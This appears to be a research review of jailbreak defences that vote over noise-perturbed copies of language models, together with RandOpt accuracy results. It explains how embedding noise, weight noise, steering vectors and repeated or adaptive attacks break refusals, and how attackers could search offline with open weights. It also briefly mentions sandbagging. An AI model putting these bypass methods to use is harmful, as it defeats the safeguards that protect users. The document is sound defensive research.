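Random noise understates the worst case. When Gu and colleagues used the network's gradients to choose a harmful direction, the unsafe rate at the weakest layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 82%, compared with 41% for random noise. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between random and worst-case changes to the weights.

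Hase and colleagues use noise on the embeddings as a defence, but such noise can also make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, report that with repeated draws of noise, each of six models eventually gave an unsafe answer to every JailbreakBench request. This could happen even if far fewer than half of the draws for a request produced unsafe answers.

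### Steering vectors made for other purposes

An operator who builds a panel from steering vectors would probably use vectors designed to change some ordinary behaviour. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited vectors of this kind, which pushed six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness or self-awareness. They tested each vector on the JailbreakBench requests, both plain and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

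Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the model and the trait. On plain requests, the change was usually below 15 points. The direction was sometimes hard to guess from the trait. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful.

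Li and colleagues explain these effects by the angle between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and adding it to the activations makes a model refuse. Cosine similarity measures how much a steering vector overlaps with this direction, from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for vectors that point the same way. Attacks were more successful with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and less successful with vectors that pointed along it. Under one of the jailbreak templates, overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest.

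Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the 30 most harmful features from their sparse autoencoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.027. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the harmful features were almost as unrelated to refusal as random directions are.

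The two findings are compatible if there is more than one way to disrupt a refusal, and Li and colleagues' results support this. Overlap with the refusal direction predicts which of their steering vectors do harm, but removing the part of each vector that lay along that direction reduced the vectors' effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25% in most models. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed.

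A steering vector that opposes the refusal direction tends to weaken refusals on many prompts at once. Random vectors overlap little with the refusal direction, and about half of them point slightly towards refusal, so this kind of harm should largely cancel out in a vote among randomly perturbed copies, but not in a vote among copies whose vectors all oppose refusal.

Vectors can have this effect even if they come entirely from harmless data. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked, and the JSON vector, for example, raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. But both also made jailbreaks more successful, with attack success rates of nearly 99% in some tests. The researchers attribute this to the vectors favouring a helpful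 or structured opening in the first few tokens, which makes a refusal less likely.

Suppose an operator applies the JSON vector to every request, so that all five copies carry it, and then adds separate noise to each copy. If the vector raises a prompt's failure share from 0.3 to 0.7, the five-copy vote fails 84% of the time instead of 16%. The operator would therefore need to measure failure shares with the vector in place.

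### What the rates imply for a vote

An average of 4.6% is encouraging because, as calculated earlier, a very large vote would then fail on less than 9.2% of prompts, or at most nine of the 100 requests. The category rates lower this limit further. In the fraud category, the ten failure shares add up to 1.3, so at most two of those requests can have a share above one half. In the categories with a rate of 0.1%, no request can have a share that high.

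Within these limits, the vote's failure rate depends on how evenly the failures are spread across requests. A five-copy vote would fail on fraud requests 1.8% of the time if each request broke 13% of copies, but about 10% of the time if one of the ten requests broke every copy and the other nine each broke about 3%.

Korznikov and colleagues publish a failure share for only one individual request, the one about bombs. At the highest strength, its failure share was 18% on Llama, and a five-copy vote would have failed on it about 4% of the time. For the full set of requests, they instead count how many each direction broke. Of the 1,000 random directions, 387 broke at least five requests on Llama and 313 did on Qwen. These counts show which directions are dangerous, but a vote's failure rate also depends on which requests fail most often. The underlying data would be enough to identify those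 requests, since 1,000 answers per request determine each failure share to within about three percentage points.

Differences between directions matter mainly for a fixed panel, where a harmful direction, once drawn, stays in use. The 1,000 features from the sparse autoencoder varied widely in how much harm they did: 183 broke no requests, and the worst broke 35. If all had been equally harmful and had broken requests independently, fewer than ten would have broken none. An operator could screen a fixed panel for harmful features, but Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature's effect on one category is a poor guide to its effect on others, so a short test would miss many problems.

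Gu and colleagues come closest to publishing the share of copies that fail on each prompt. For each of four models, they print a grid with a column for each prompt and a row for each layer, and colour the cells where noise produced an unsafe answer. If a panel's copies each had noise at a different layer, the coloured fraction of a column would be the share of copies that fail on that prompt. The coloured cells form vertical stripes because a prompt that fails at one layer tends to fail at many others. This pattern makes voting ineffective and is the strongest evidence against it in these experiments.

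The stripes are limited evidence because Gu and colleagues used one random seed throughout, and a disturbance at one layer carries over into the next, so neighbouring layers are not independent trials. Which prompts fail also varies considerably by layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, 92% of prompts failed at one or more layers but only 42% failed at the weakest layer, so at least half of all prompts failed at some other layer but not at that one. The grids still show that a low average failure rate does not guarantee a safe vote. If single copies fail 42% of the time on average, a very large vote could fail on anything from none of the prompts to nearly 84% of them.

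Li and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues, who studied purposeful steering vectors, report averages over prompts for each vector. Dubey and colleagues report whether a prompt ever succeeded. *The Instability of Safety*, by Larsen, comes closer to the data needed to predict a vote because it compares repeated runs of each prompt, though it uses ordinary sampling without internal noise. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts on four models, with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. On 18% to 28% of the prompts, a model refused in some runs and complied in others. Most prompts gave the same result every time, so the models' consistency varied by prompt even without internal perturbation.

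The unperturbed models in *The Rogue Scalpel* refused all 100 requests, so a vote over perturbed copies cannot do better than the original model on these prompts. The noise creates failures, and the vote removes most or all of them. To be worthwhile as a defence, the vote has to succeed on prompts that already jailbreak the original model, and none of these experiments reports how often perturbed copies fail on those prompts.

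Some of the vectors that Li and colleagues tested made successful jailbreaks much rarer. But a single copy with such a vector would bring most of that benefit without a vote, and it could also refuse many more harmless requests, as Qwen models did with one vector that strengthened refusals.

### Making refusals withstand perturbation

If the perturbed copies are too unreliable, the operator can correct the perturbation or retrain the model. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) takes the first approach. It searches for a single direction to remove from a steering vector, so that the steered model is at least as likely as the original to begin a refusal when it receives a harmful request. The edited vector must also keep its intended effect and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests.

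The tests covered three behaviours and seven attack scenarios, including three types of attack that the search had not used. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst case in brackets.

| Model version | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Steered | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
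| Steered, refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Steered, learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped little on two of the three models, which supports the view that refusal depends on more than one direction. Removing the learned direction brought attack success close to or below the original rate. Averaging over vectors can hide the worst cases. Steered copies of Llama failed 12.5% of the time on average, but 51.2% of the time in one case. An operator who chose that vector for most of a panel could lose about half the votes under that attack. The correction greatly reduces this risk, but it requires a separate search for each vector, so it suits a small fixed panel better than noise drawn afresh for every query.

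Retraining the model could protect against many perturbations at once. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) follows ordinary safety training with zeroth-order optimisation, which compares the losses of slightly and randomly perturbed copies of the model, then moves the weights in the direction that seems to reduce the loss. The paper tests the resulting models with noise added to the weights or activations, and under quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits.

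Gu and colleagues used layer-wise adversarial patch training, which trains a model directly on activation noise. They first collected 4,862 cases in which noise at a known layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They then added random noise at that layer and trained the model to give its original safe answer anyway, using 60% of the cases and only 20 training steps. Finally, they averaged the new weights with the old ones, giving the new weights as much influence as they could without lowering accuracy on a commonsense test by more than five points.

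In tests on the remaining cases, at the weakest layer and its neighbours, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 57% to 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 29% to 9% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 35% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B. The new weights received just 10% of the influence in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50% in the other two models, so the limit on lost accuracy probably explains much of the difference. The tests of general ability consisted of maths and commonsense questions, which would not show whether the trained models refuse harmless requests more often.

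In the first version of their paper, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), Gu and colleagues described these failures as concentrated in certain fragile layers that training could repair. In the 2026 version, they now stress that the weakest layer moves after training, as it did in Qwen2.5 7B, from layer 14 to layer 19. They warn that repairing one layer may expose another, although failure rates fell across the network as a whole, including at layers that the training had not targeted.

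For a vote across layers, the important prompts are those that failed at nearly every layer before training. If training makes them fail at fewer than half of the layers, the vote can start to result in a refusal. If training only helps with prompts that failed at a few layers, the average failure rate falls but a large vote gains almost nothing, because it would already have resulted in a refusal for those prompts. Gu and colleagues report their post-training results by layer, which doesn't show which kind of prompt improved.

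## Defences that vote over internal noise, and attacks designed against them

Only a few experiments have tested a vote over noisy copies of a language model against prompts that already jailbreak the original. Such votes have been tested for longer on image classifiers, where the counterpart of a jailbreak is an adversarial example, an image altered to cause a wrong label.

### Noise layers in image classifiers

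Random Self-Ensemble, the 2017 method that introduced the idea, puts a layer of Gaussian noise before each convolution layer of a network. Liu and colleagues trained the network with the noise on, then ran each test image through it 50 times and averaged the predicted probabilities. They attacked it with the Carlini-Wagner method, which searches for a small change to an image that causes an error, and assumed that the attacker knew about the randomization. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that is 92% accurate when not attacked. A higher attack strength puts more weight on causing an error relative to keeping the change small.

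| Attack strength | Plain network | Random Self-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 8.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.06 | 5.1% | 79.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 34.8% |

The paper's abstract quotes the 86% figure, but at the highest strength in the table the defence got only about a third of the images right.

The network had to be trained with noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise to an ordinary trained network only at test time, it classified about 20% of unaltered images correctly. Under weaker attacks, averaging 50 noisy copies was about eight percentage points more accurate than using one, but under the strongest attacks it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues suspect that a strong attack fools most copies, so a single copy is more likely to be right than the group, as happens in a majority vote when more than half the copies fail.

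In a later comparison, *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) lists Random Self-Ensemble at a much lower 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent. This attack changes an image in small steps and may shift each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack and its limits differ from those in the original test, so 40% does not refute 86%, and each figure describes the defence only against the attack that produced it.

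### Attacks that average over the noise

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the error. In a noisy network, the gradient differs on every pass, and a change that fools the network under one draw of the noise may not fool it under the next. A defence can therefore look strong merely because the noise makes the gradient hard to follow, which is called gradient obfuscation. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many draws to find the direction that increases the error of a typical copy.

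Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. One of the six randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and had said it was computationally impossible to attack over more of the random transformations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy to zero with an attack that averaged over these transformations.

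For that result, an attack counted as successful only if the image fooled the classifier in all ten draws. Such an image would very probably fool it in well over half of all possible draws, so a majority vote would have failed on it as well.

Another of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets activations to zero, much as dropout does. Athalye and colleagues first reported reducing its accuracy to zero. But Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that Athalye's team had attacked a re-implementation weaker than the real defence. The correct version withstood the original attack but was not robust, since a new attack cut its accuracy to 0.1%.

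Noise on the weights has had a similar test. Parametric Noise Injection, a 2019 method by Zhezhi He and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the size of the noise during training. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) retested it on ImageNet photographs in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They trained all the networks, including ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and DeiT-S (an image transformer), on adversarial examples, with and without the noise. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255.

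| Network | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack that averages over the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| ResNet-50, noise on weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, noise on activations | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.0% | 27.2% | – |
| DeiT-S, noise on some weights | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under the ordinary attack, adding noise to the weights seems to make ResNet-50 about ten points more accurate. When the attack averages over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network is six points less accurate than the one without noise. The method had earlier passed a standard checklist of five symptoms of gradient obfuscation, so Popovic and colleagues consider the checklist insufficient. They don't describe a vote, so their results concern noisy networks in general. A vote would have to recover more than those six points to be worth using.

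The strongest results for a noise layer come from Eustratiadis and colleagues' defence, which adds noise just before the network's final layer and trains the noise and that layer's weights to align. On CIFAR-10, it kept 71.4% accuracy under a gradient attack that averaged over 50 draws of the noise, compared with 3.9% for an undefended network. Its accuracy without an attack stayed at 93%. Fitting the noise to an already trained network gave only 41.6% accuracy under attack. Averaging ten noisy passes at test time lowered the defence's accuracy under attack from 71.4% to 68.8%, so the benefit did not come from combining passes, as a vote would.

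Even the 71% is probably too high. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tried the Square Attack, which does not use gradients. With the same limit on pixel changes, it reduced accuracy to 49.0%, whereas a gradient attack with 100 restarts reduced it only to 71.2%. An attack with less information should not do better, and this reversal is one of the five symptoms on the checklist. They checked for that symptom with a different attack, which alters only a few pixels, and did not find it.

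Noise offers little protection once an attacker takes it into account. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the average over all possible draws of the noise is itself one fixed classifier, so a fair test must attack that average, using enough draws to estimate it well. A very large vote is also a fixed classifier, because its answer no longer depends on the particular draws, and the noise can help only if it has made that classifier harder to fool. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) conclude that defences without a principled use of randomness "rarely benefit from its addition".

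### RESTA

RESTA (January 2025) uses the same idea to defend a language model against jailbreaks. It adds noise to the embeddings of the user's prompt and chooses each of the first 20 response tokens by a vote across ten noisy copies. Unlike the image classifiers, the language model was not trained on noise.

Hase and colleagues compared four kinds of noise. Normal noise is Gaussian in every dimension. Hard directional noise changes only the length of each embedding vector. Soft directional noise is larger in the dimensions where the embedding has large entries, and orthogonal noise is perpendicular to the embedding. On Vicuna-13B, normal noise went from having almost no effect on GCG to defending against it completely as its standard deviation per dimension rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Hard directional noise needed 0.2 to 1.2, because it acts in one direction instead of accumulating over thousands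 of dimensions.

They used attack prompts made by GCG, PAIR and RS, which combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters judged whether each response was safe. Two further tests measured usefulness on harmless prompts. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's responses over reference responses. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. The table gives the results for Vicuna-13B, with dashes for combinations that the summary of results omits.

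| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | RS succeeds | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 96% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 66% | 68% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, hard noise 0.4 | – | 50% | – | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| RESTA, hard noise 0.8 | 9% | – | – | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, hard noise 1.0 | 2% | 30% | – | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| RESTA, soft noise 1.5 | – | – | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |

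RESTA blocked more attacks than SmoothLLM and preserved more of the model's usefulness. But at the noise level that worked best against GCG and PAIR, Vicuna followed only 27.5% of the IFEval prompts, down from 47%, even though RESTA intervenes in only the first 20 tokens. Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell much less, so an operator who checked only the general quality of the responses could miss that the model had become worse at following exact instructions.

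Hase and colleagues also ran RESTA's token vote with random character changes in place of embedding noise. At the same IFEval score of 31.4%, GCG succeeded 44% of the time with character changes and 9% with embedding noise, so the type of noise matters a lot. They do not report results for a single noisy copy, so it is unclear how much the vote adds to the effect of the noise alone.

On Llama 2 7B, they tested only the RS prompts, because few of the available GCG and PAIR prompts worked on that model. Light noise cut RS's success rate from 69% to zero, while the IFEval score fell only from 38.3% to 36.8%. Character changes also cut the success rate to zero, so these prompts seem easy to disrupt by any means.

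All the attack prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose contributors had developed them against undefended models, so the results show how RESTA performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it. RESTA also has no certificate, and ten votes would be too few for a useful one. Hard directional noise varies only along the embedding's own direction, so the Gaussian theorem would not cover a token substitution that changes the vector's direction. After 20 tokens, the unperturbed model takes over with the attacker's complete prompt in its context, and the vote cannot correct anything it generates from then on.

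### Nonsense suffixes and fluent persuasion

At the same noise level, RESTA let through 2% of the GCG prompts but 30% of the PAIR prompts. A GCG string works only because of its exact tokens, which an optimisation program selected for their effect on the model. Noise on the embeddings moves the input away from the point where that effect occurs, so most copies respond to the plain harmful request that remains, which the model has learned to refuse.

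PAIR's prompts use a story or pretext, spread over many words, to persuade the model. If a model can understand text despite the noise, it can also understand the pretext. Noise strong enough to hide the pretext from most copies would also obscure the meaning of ordinary sentences, making the model less useful to honest users. The table is consistent with this explanation, since the lightest noise, at 0.4, reduced usefulness only slightly but still let half of the PAIR prompts succeed.

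RESTA is thus most effective against attacks that are already easy to recognise. Hase and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Without noise or voting, it caught all the GCG prompts and rejected fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It was almost useless against PAIR and RS, so an operator would need something like RESTA for those attacks.

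### Detecting jailbreaks with embedding noise

The group that developed disrupt-and-rectify smoothing has also used embedding noise without majority voting. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that successful jailbreaks are rare points surrounded by similar prompts that the model would refuse. Their detector searches for a perturbation of the prompt's embeddings that makes the model refuse, and rejects the prompt if it finds one within a set number of tries.

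The search focuses on the prompt's last token, because disturbing it triggered refusals more often than disturbing harmful words, fictional elements or random tokens. Lin and colleagues found that many successful disturbances had moved an embedding close to one of a few "anchor" tokens, which differ between model families. The detector therefore first moves embeddings towards each anchor in four steps, then tries random noise strengths.

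As the noise gets stronger, the output alternates between refusal and compliance, and above a certain strength it becomes gibberish. A modest increase in noise can therefore turn a refusal back into compliance. This is a problem for a majority vote at a fixed noise level, whereas the detector needs only one refusal. Noise on hidden activations rarely caused refusals, and did so less often in deeper layers, so the method would probably work poorly with this kind of noise.

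On Vicuna-13B, the detector reduced PAIR's success rate from 69% to zero and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 75% to 26%. IFEval stayed at 47% and AlpacaEval barely changed. The detector wrongly rejected at most 2% of the harmless prompts in those two collections. Neither focuses on borderline requests, such as the phishing email for a security course, where a single refusal among many tries seems much more likely.

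Jailbreaks on Vicuna took an average of about ten tries to detect. The search stops early only when it finds a refusal, so a harmless prompt uses every try allowed. With a limit of 50 tries, that could mean up to 50 extra runs of the model, although each run only has to be long enough to show whether the model refuses.

### Searching for prompts that break most copies

An attacker who knows how a defence draws its noise can judge a prompt by the share of copies that fail on it, instead of by its effect on the original model. To defeat a large vote, the attacker needs a prompt on which more than half of the copies fail. The attacks on image classifiers did the equivalent by averaging over the noise.

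Text is harder to optimise than images, because an attacker has to replace whole tokens instead of adjusting pixels slightly. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They had more success with other methods, including search guided by a language model, reinforcement learning and attacks devised by people. They tested these on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over a model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

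Two of these defences guard against prompt injection, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. None of the 12 defences votes over noisy copies, so these results do not measure how well such a vote would work. They do show that a low success rate for a fixed set of prompts reveals little about how a defence would hold up against an informed attacker. RESTA's original results are also success rates for fixed sets of prompts.

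There are few adaptive tests of smoothing for language models. Chen, Wei and colleagues optimised attacks against SmoothLLM, which adds noise to the text. Lin and colleagues appear to have published the only adaptive test of defences that add noise inside the model. They ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo directly against models with each defence in place, so that the attacks could adjust to it. The table shows the success rates on Vicuna-13B.

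| Defence | PAIR, ordinary | PAIR, adapted | AutoDAN-Turbo, ordinary | AutoDAN-Turbo, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| SmoothLLM | 55% | 63% | 52% | 52% |
| RESTA | 30% | 36% | 44% | 48% |
| Embedding-noise detector | 0% | 2% | 26% | 33% |

The small increases are only weak evidence for the noise-based defences, because PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are general-purpose attacks and Lin and colleagues describe no version that averages over many draws of the noise. On Qwen2.5 7B, adapting AutoDAN-Turbo to RESTA even lowered its success rate, from 49% to 46%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as before, so either the adaptation was weak or differences of a few points are mostly chance.

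Lin and colleagues probably took their ordinary figures for RESTA from Hase and colleagues' earlier paper instead of running the defence again. On Vicuna the figures in the two papers match, although the undefended success rates for GCG differ, at 80% and 94%. In Lin and colleagues' row for RESTA, the result against RS is one that Hase and colleagues obtained with soft noise, while the usefulness scores come from hard noise. If Lin and colleagues did reuse the figures, the rise from 30% to 36% partly reflects a change of experiment.

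The figures for the adapted attacks are best read as lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve against RESTA. Even so, more than a third of the PAIR attacks and nearly half of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks succeeded.

### Repeated attempts

If the operator draws fresh noise for every query, an attacker can also send the same prompt again. When a vote fails on a prompt with probability V, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

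1 − (1 − V)^n

In the earlier example where every prompt breaks 4.6% of copies, a five-copy vote fails 0.09% of the time. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 60% chance of at least one success, roughly the same as with 20 tries against single copies. The vote multiplies the number of tries an attacker needs by about 50, which is useful but would not stop a program that sends queries automatically.

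A larger panel helps much more. With 51 copies, the vote's failure rate on the same prompt is less than one in a billion billion, so repeating it is pointless. But an attacker can first search for a prompt with a higher failure share and then repeat that one. A prompt with a failure share of 0.3 defeats a 51-copy vote only 0.14% of the time, but it has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. If the noise is redrawn on each try, a prompt that usually breaks fewer than half the copies can still succeed, as long as its failure share is close enough to one half that a majority sometimes fails by chance.

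Real prompts differ in their failure shares, which changes the result considerably. Under the beta distribution used earlier, with the same 4.6% average and a correlation of 0.2, a five-copy vote fails on 1.8% of prompts at the first try. An attacker with 1,000 tries per prompt would break about a quarter of the prompts. Most of the rest have failure shares so low that breaking them would take thousands more tries.

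*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured these differences by using embedding noise as an attack, without a voting defence. Biroli set the noise so that a typical try produced an unsafe answer 1% to 5% of the time, then counted how many of 400 harmful requests had succeeded at least once as the number of tries grew. For Qwen2.5 7B, the fitted formula gives the median request a success rate of about 1.2% per try. If every request had that rate, practically all of them would succeed within 1,000 tries, but with the fitted variation in rates between requests, the formula predicts that about 7% would not. Under stricter labelling, up to 43 of the 400 requests had still never succeeded after 10,000 tries.

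Repeated tries also magnify a judge's mistakes, since one false alarm among thousands of answers is enough to count a request as broken. In a human audit of answers from Qwen2.5 3B, only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Repetition is therefore less dangerous than the main judge's counts suggest, though the danger is not zero.

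### Fixed noise, rate limits and monitoring

The simplest defence against an attacker who resubmits the same input is to use the same noise every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared fresh and fixed noise for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell with fresh noise as the attacker resubmitted the same images, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed the same with fixed noise.

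Fixing the noise also did little to help a gradient attack. With about five or more copies, fixed and fresh noise were equally robust, even though the attacker knew the fixed noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing protects by averaging over nearby points, and that unpredictability adds nothing. Fixed noise did weaken another defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a second network. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise.

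Fixing the panel's noise also invalidates a smoothing certificate if the attacker knows that noise. Keeping the seed secret makes an attack harder, but a certificate that depends on a secret is weaker than one that holds against an attacker who knows the whole system.

For a language model, fixed noise only defends against an attacker who repeats the exact same prompt. An operator could use one panel for every prompt, or compute the seed from the prompt and a secret key so that each wording gets its own noise. Either way, an attacker can still try 1,000 different wordings of a request. Best-of-N jailbreaking, introduced by John Hughes and colleagues in 2024, repeatedly tries random variations of a refused prompt, and its success rate keeps rising with the number of attempts.

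Limits on the number of queries help with both kinds of retry. At a failure rate of 0.09% per query, an attacker has about a 1.8% chance of success in 20 tries and about 9% in 100. But an attacker with 50 accounts and 20 tries on each is back at 1,000 tries and a 60% chance, so the operator also has to look for similar prompts across accounts. A thousand versions of one harmful request, nearly all of them refused, should stand out, and the operator can block the accounts before one succeeds. Lucas and colleagues' argument assumes that attackers can make queries easily and without risk, which these measures are meant to prevent.

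They work less well against an attacker who searches for prompts outside the operator's system. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can run noisy copies privately, without query limits or monitoring, and send the operator only a prompt that breaks most of them. Even a vote over many copies will then probably fail on the first query, whether the noise is fixed or redrawn for each query.

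## Accuracy gains from voting over randomly perturbed weights

The evidence for voting is much stronger when nobody is trying to defeat it. On mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, voting among perturbed copies of a small language model often produces far fewer errors than using the model alone. The best-known demonstration is RandOpt, which Gan and Isola introduced in *Neural Thickets* in March 2026.

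### How RandOpt works

In Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, the operator makes up to 5,000 copies of a model by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 to its weights. The operator then scores each copy on the same 200 training questions with known answers and keeps the best 50 as a fixed voting panel.

The search requires a million answers, but the copies are independent, so they can all run at once. On 200 processors, a search with 2,000 draws took 3.2 minutes. The table shows the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, alone and with 5,000 draws.

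| Task | What the model must do | Model alone | RandOpt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Reach a target number by arithmetic | 64.8% | 85.0% | 20.2 |
| USPTO | Assign a chemical reaction to one of ten classes | 27.2% | 43.0% | 15.8 |
| MATH-500 | Solve competition problems | 60.6% | 73.7% | 13.1 |
| MBPP | Write a short Python program | 65.9% | 75.1% | 9.2 |
| OlympiadBench | Solve olympiad problems | 28.7% | 35.4% | 6.7 |
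| GSM8K | Solve school word problems | 82.9% | 89.5% | 6.6 |
| ROCStories | Put five shuffled sentences in order | 64.0% | 64.5% | 0.5 |

Models trained with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, reached only 69.0% and 68.5% on Countdown with the same amount of training computation as RandOpt. But those models answered each question once, while RandOpt answered it 50 times. When Gan and Isola gave the trained models a 50-answer vote too, accuracy rose to about 79%.

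### Specialists and formatting

Gan and Isola attribute the gains to a "thicket" of better solutions around the trained weights. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of randomly perturbed copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion.

Gan and Isola also ranked 500 copies on each of the seven tasks and measured how well the rankings agreed. They call the copies specialists because those that were good at one task tended to be worse at others. The rankings agreed less as models grew. A panel of copies chosen for arithmetic may be worse than the original model at chemistry.

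Part of the gain comes from formatting. With Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, voting got 86.7% of questions right. On 19.0% of questions, the original model had the right number in the wrong format, and voting fixed the format. On another 12.3%, voting corrected a wrong number, and on 0.7% it lost an answer the original model had right. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under this strict check, but Gan and Isola's main results put it at 79.8%. The share due to formatting therefore depends heavily on how strict the grader is, and a more lenient grader could recover that part of the gain without voting.

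The RandOpt paper argues that the noise was probably not undoing sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B. That model's training data and methods are public and include no deliberate sandbagging.

### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues confirmed the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026) but challenged the explanation for them. Running the original code on OLMo, they measured gains of 25.2 points on Countdown and 19.0 on MATH-500. They then tested how much of the network has to change.

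On Countdown, adding noise to any single block of layers recovered much of the gain, and later blocks worked best. Even within the first block, noise on one component, such as the matrix that writes the attention output, was enough. Noise on any one of the components tested recovered at least 85% of the full improvement from 66.6% to 90.8%.

In their most important experiment, they left the network unchanged. For each copy, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's logit at every step. These biases stayed the same from one question to the next, so a copy might always slightly favour "so" over "therefore". Otherwise, they followed RandOpt's procedure, with the same selection on 200 examples and the same vote among 50 copies.

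The table compares these panels on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The last column shows a vote among 50 samples from the unchanged model, with no selection. The weight-noise panel in the fourth column used 1,000 draws, except on Countdown, where it used 2,000.

| Task | Model alone | Weight noise, 5,000 draws | Weight noise, 1,000 draws | Output biases, 1,000 draws | Ordinary sampling with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
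| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 46.2% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| ROCStories | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.4% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

Output biases match or beat weight noise on most of the reasoning tasks, with a fifth as many draws. Some of the differences are tiny, such as the two-problem gap on MATH-500 (80.7% versus 81.3% of 300 problems).

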